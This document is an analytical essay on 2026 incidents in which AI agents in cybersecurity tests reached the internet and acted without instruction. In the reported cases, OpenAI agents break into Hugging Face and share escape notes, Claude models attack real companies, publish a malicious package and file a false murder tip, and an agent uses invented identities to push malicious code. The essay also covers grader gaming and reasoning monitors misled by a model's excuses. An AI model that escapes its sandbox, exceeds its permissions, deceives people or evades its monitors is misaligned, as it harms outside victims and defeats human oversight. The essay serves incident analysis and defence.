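In 2026 several AI agents got into other organisations' computers although nobody had told them to. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and use websites, step after step, until it finishes a task. The people in the earlier cases had either made a mistake or had something to hide, but AI agents often fit neither description. These agents hadn't broken down as a relay does, and most of them made no effort to hide from people. Whoever found their traces had to work out what had left them and how much they mattered.

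### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox with no intended route to the internet, and without the safeguards that its customers' models have. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't plan to release, caused most of the damage.

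In a technical report published afterwards, OpenAI sets out what its staff could have noticed and what they did.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training leave one another notes on an internal server that stores software packages | None that OpenAI describes |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access | None that OpenAI describes |
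| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a scan of the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package server goes down | Responders discover a compromise, take the server offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None that OpenAI describes |
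| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None that OpenAI describes |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Responders investigate |
| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had collected match ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

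The outage of 4 July looked the most like an ordinary fault. The agents' traffic had overloaded the server, so an engineer could have restarted it, correctly recorded the cause as overload and stopped there. The responders looked further and uncovered a compromise. They found an account that no member of staff had created and signs that somebody had administrator access.

OpenAI doesn't say that its staff ever blamed a mundane fault. On 27 June the responders knew that an ExploitGym run had produced the scan, and that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The failure was largely in judging what this meant. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board in early July, or see why agents talking to each other mattered, although one team had seen the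 board in May and another in June. Similarly, Israeli leaders in 1973 didn't know what most of their own analysts thought.

OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to let the run continue. One possible reason is that hacking is expected in a hacking test. Suppose 50% of contained runs and 90% of escaped runs set off a network alert. The alert then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and a responder could reasonably dismiss it. But the responders had also learned that the agents were using the server to reach other systems, which a contained run should almost never do. If 1% of contained runs and 50% of escaped runs do this, the likelihood ratio is 50.

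The repair on 5 and 6 July would probably have been enough if the problem had been an ordinary fault. OpenAI closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's developer. It then resumed its cyber evaluations, and within about a day agents reached the internet again by a different route.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days by combining signals that meant little separately. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The company didn't yet know which model was involved, and suggested either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open model that had none. It was neither of these, but a model that its own developer had been testing. Ruling out a fault makes an attack certain only if there are no other possibilities, and few people would have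 listed a developer's test as one.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence. OpenAI did not connect its 19 July alert to the intrusion until it found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had left on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found the same account in its own investigation.

### A new rule for stopping

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that on-call teams should pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required them to show that continuing was safe.

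This roughly follows from using a decision threshold when a break-in would do much more harm than a pause. If a break-in is 1,000 times as harmful as pausing a run, the threshold for pausing is a 0.1% probability of a break-in, and half an hour of investigation will seldom bring the probability below that.

Whether staff follow the rule will depend on the number of false alarms. Suppose a laboratory makes a million runs a month. If 1 harmless run in 10,000 sets off a severe alert, staff get about three false alarms a day. If 1 in 1,000 does, they get more than thirty and would probably lose faith in the alerts, as Axelsson's operators did.

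OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though an incident is easier to catch when you already know what it looked like. Staff received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue, so another warning would have helped only if they had responded to it differently.

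### How long it took to trace the agents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Claude models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises.

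Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into an unrelated company's application. Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organisations and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything.

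The first search also missed a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January. Anthropic discovered it in August among records that the search had left out, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

On the night of 18 July, another Claude model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. In the tip, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but didn't cover filling in forms. The police email system marked the tip as spam, so no investigator read it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September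 and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports delays in disclosing or confirming breaches in two further cases. Its figures are second-hand, as it is an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga. OpenAI told Australia about a breach of the government's Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

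| Case | Act | What ended the delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | 9 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic found the tip | 72 days |
| | | Anthropic told the police | 81 days |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | Date not given | OpenAI told the Australian government | 84 days |
| Claude models, three organisations | April onwards | Anthropic found the incidents | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
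| Gemini, three companies | May | Google confirmed the breach | About 4 months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, third parties | January | Anthropic found the incident | At least 6 months |

The figures for Medicare and Gemini measure the time until the company told somebody, so the companies may have known earlier. Still, nearly all of these delays are long enough to threaten the evidence. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Under that policy, Australian investigators would have had six days left to save the first record of the breach, and the companies that Gemini entered would have lost theirs. The evidence survived in Philadelphia, where police found the false tip still in the spam folder in October, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*.

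### How often agents do this

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, or about 1 in 23,500, led to unauthorised access. They amounted to three incidents, because four of the runs were repeats of the same exercise against the same company. Some reports, such as Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, mistakenly count six incidents.

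After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported a far higher rate. In its July tests, agents took unauthorised action against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. Investigators found no harm from the 19 actions.

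| Unauthorised runs | Runs searched | Rate | What the runs were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | Claude evaluations with possible internet access |
| 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million | Claude transcripts of many kinds |
| 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 | UK hacking tests with open internet access and some safeguards off |

None of these figures is a failure rate for the AI systems people normally use. The British testers wanted to see what the models could do at their most capable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. With only 122 runs, the true rate under those conditions could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 14%, even if the runs were independent.

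Anthropic's low rate and the institute's high one may be compatible. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude *could* have got online, probably including a great many where it never had a working connection or any reason to use one. If only 1 in 1,000 of the runs combined a live connection with a task that pushed Claude to use it, there were about 141 such runs, and six would be about 4% of them.

The choice between these rates matters when judging an alert. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of runs that go out of bounds and 10% of the others. At the British rate, a flagged run has a 45% chance of having gone out of bounds, but at 1 in 23,500 the chance is 0.04%. A laboratory that took its base rate from all of its runs would dismiss alerts about the few runs that most needed attention.

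Nobody has a complete count of incidents. According to TechRadar, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October, and about half of these reached an outside party. A Mitiga executive has counted over 80.

### Agents as faults

There is a good case for treating these incidents as faults in how people set up the tests. The agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks, and defects in the tests diverted them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This pattern suggests a fault that engineers could repair.

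Other fixes also seem to work. OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and software that its customers' versions use could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic thinks its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

The agents also did little to hide from people. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records to fool the programs that graded them, but they described these attempts openly in their reasoning, and there was little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. Hugging Face mentioned "decoy activity" in its logs, but this was before anyone knew whose agents they were. Thousands of failed attempts by exploring agents might look similar to decoys.

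In July, Anthropic favoured this reading and said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. It later withdrew much of that assessment, mainly because of Mythos 5.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet it could see was real. It then decided that the internet was a simulation, and explained away each anomaly as part of a test. It didn't recognise some of the certificates that identify websites, and took this as evidence of a simulation, although the certificates were genuine. It took the date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the scene. When strangers' computers began to install the package, it attributed that to the test too.

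Anthropic checked Mythos 5's reasoning that it was in a simulation in two ways. It showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model that hadn't seen the rest of the run, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. It also restarted the run from various points with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Its belief in a simulation may therefore have been more of an excuse for attacking than a reason. Anthropic concedes that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

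One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. An operator makes the same mistake by trusting a maintenance note that a saboteur wrote, although the model's reasoning could have misled the monitor without any intent to deceive.

### Agents as adversaries

The best reason to class OpenAI's agents with adversaries is that they looked for another way round after a repair, which ordinary faults don't do. Worn parts and software bugs have no aim, so an engineer can't use statistics about them to estimate how long a barrier will last against something that keeps trying to get past it.

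Suppose a sandbox has a flaw that a random error would trigger once in 10,000 tries. An agent that makes 1,000 independent tries during a long run has a 9.5% chance of finding it. If 100 agents do this, at least one is almost certain to succeed. If that agent leaves a note, the other 99 can get out too. OpenAI's agents shared what they found in this way, so their successes were not independent. Within 13 hours of running their first command on one Hugging Face machine, they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

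Misconfiguration can't explain the British cases, because the testers deliberately gave the agents internet access. Eurasia Review reports that in one case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Whoever was behind Jia Tan probably used the same tactic on the maintainer of XZ Utils. Inventing people to hide who is making a request is covert by any ordinary standard, whatever the agent's purpose. The false witness in Philadelphia was also invented, though that seems more like a model filling in a form with whatever would fit.

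Unlike an adaptive adversary, most of these agents showed no sign of caring what the defenders thought. OpenAI's agents adapted to locks and network controls, but they drew attention to themselves when their traffic brought down a server, whereas a saboteur would have kept quiet. The inspection game also describes these agents poorly, because checks can't deter an agent that has nothing to lose.

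Training could make AI agents behave as an adversary would, even if nobody intends it. OpenAI found that some forms of cheating had become more frequent because they earned its models rewards during training. If a developer penalises only the cheating that its monitors catch, it may favour models whose cheating the monitors miss.

An anomaly caused by an AI agent seems to be neither an ordinary fault nor a hidden attack. An engineer designing a sandbox should assume an opponent who tries everything, because the failure rates of ordinary equipment will make her far too optimistic. An investigator reading the records afterwards can give more weight than usual to an agent's account of what it did, because so far these agents have mostly described their actions openly. She should be less trusting of its account of why it acted.

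### The definition of a control incident

American officials have come to a similar view. In May, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was using two categories of AI incident: attacks on an AI system, and harm from its misuse or malfunction. These correspond roughly to adversaries and faults. NIST has since planned separate guidance for agents that act outside their task, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

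NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for such cases on 16 October. The National Law Review reports that they define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the task or maintain human oversight. SI stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies must now write instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

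"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. This excludes an agent that obeys hidden commands planted in a web page, and a model secretly altered to misbehave. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

On this definition, the break-in at Hugging Face was a control incident for OpenAI and an ordinary cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. OpenAI's first control incident probably came earlier, since agents had administrator access to the package server by 27 June. A laboratory that used the definition would have had a name for what the responders saw that day, which might have helped them convey its importance. The Philadelphia tip is a borderline case. The instructions didn't explicitly forbid it, but an operator who bans purchases and personal data has implicitly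 banned lying to the police about a murder. People could also disagree about whether a tip that nobody read was significant.

The definition is hard to use during an incident. Lebanon24 summarises an objection from an expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, that nobody usually knows at that point what the agent is trying to do. The investigator has a list of actions and the account that performed them, and both would look much the same if an outsider had planted the instructions.

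This gives attackers something new to imitate. If companies get used to agents straying from their tasks on their own, an attacker who takes control of one will want them to assume that this has happened again. "The agent did it" could then serve the same role as "the relay was old" did at the waterworks, and it would disguise attacks better the more often it was true. The agencies' recommended practices offer some protection because they include keeping logs that an agent can't alter and that are complete enough to reconstruct what it did. With such a log, an investigator has a chance of finding the planted instruction.

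Under the practices, investigators should also have humans verify the main facts and should cross-check them with models from a different family. Anthropic's experience supports this, because it used Claude to search for Claude's misbehaviour, and a monitor that reasons like the model it watches may treat the same excuses as valid.

### Could a catastrophe stay hidden?

The events of 2026 give only limited support to the fear that AI agents will do great damage while people attribute each trace to an ordinary cause. OpenAI staff noticed the agents repeatedly, and Hugging Face recognised an AI attack within days. Neither company seems to have settled on a reassuring explanation and stopped investigating. But they were slow to understand what the signs meant and slower to learn who was responsible. After its staff first noticed the agents, OpenAI took about eight weeks to connect them with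 an attack on another company.

But people missed some incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic reached didn't know Claude had been inside their systems, and in Philadelphia only a spam filter reacted. These cases came to light because Anthropic kept its models' transcripts and eventually searched them. It started searching because OpenAI had gone public, and OpenAI had gone public after Hugging Face did. OpenAI might have found the stolen credentials anyway, but it is uncomfortable that these discoveries depended so much on one victim publishing what it knew.

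Late attribution was tolerable because the damage was limited. Nine days is a short time for an investigation, but the agents had needed only 13 hours to get deep into Hugging Face's systems. If they had been doing something irreversible, OpenAI would have learned of its involvement a week too late. OpenAI had two chances to prevent the break-in, first at the alert on 27 June and then at the outage, both before anyone outside the company was involved.

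The cases are much weaker evidence about agents that would try to hide from people. Investigators found them largely by reading what the models had written, and a model that kept its intentions out of its reasoning would be harder to find. Anthropic's large search found all four incidents the company already knew about, which is reassuring but doesn't prove much, because a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

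A laboratory could better measure how many incidents its searchers catch by planting test cases. If it hid 50 invented transcripts of misbehaviour among the real ones and the searchers found 45, it could estimate that they catch about 90% of incidents of that kind. It could then plant another 50 in which the model gives an innocent explanation for everything it does, and see how far the detection rate falls.
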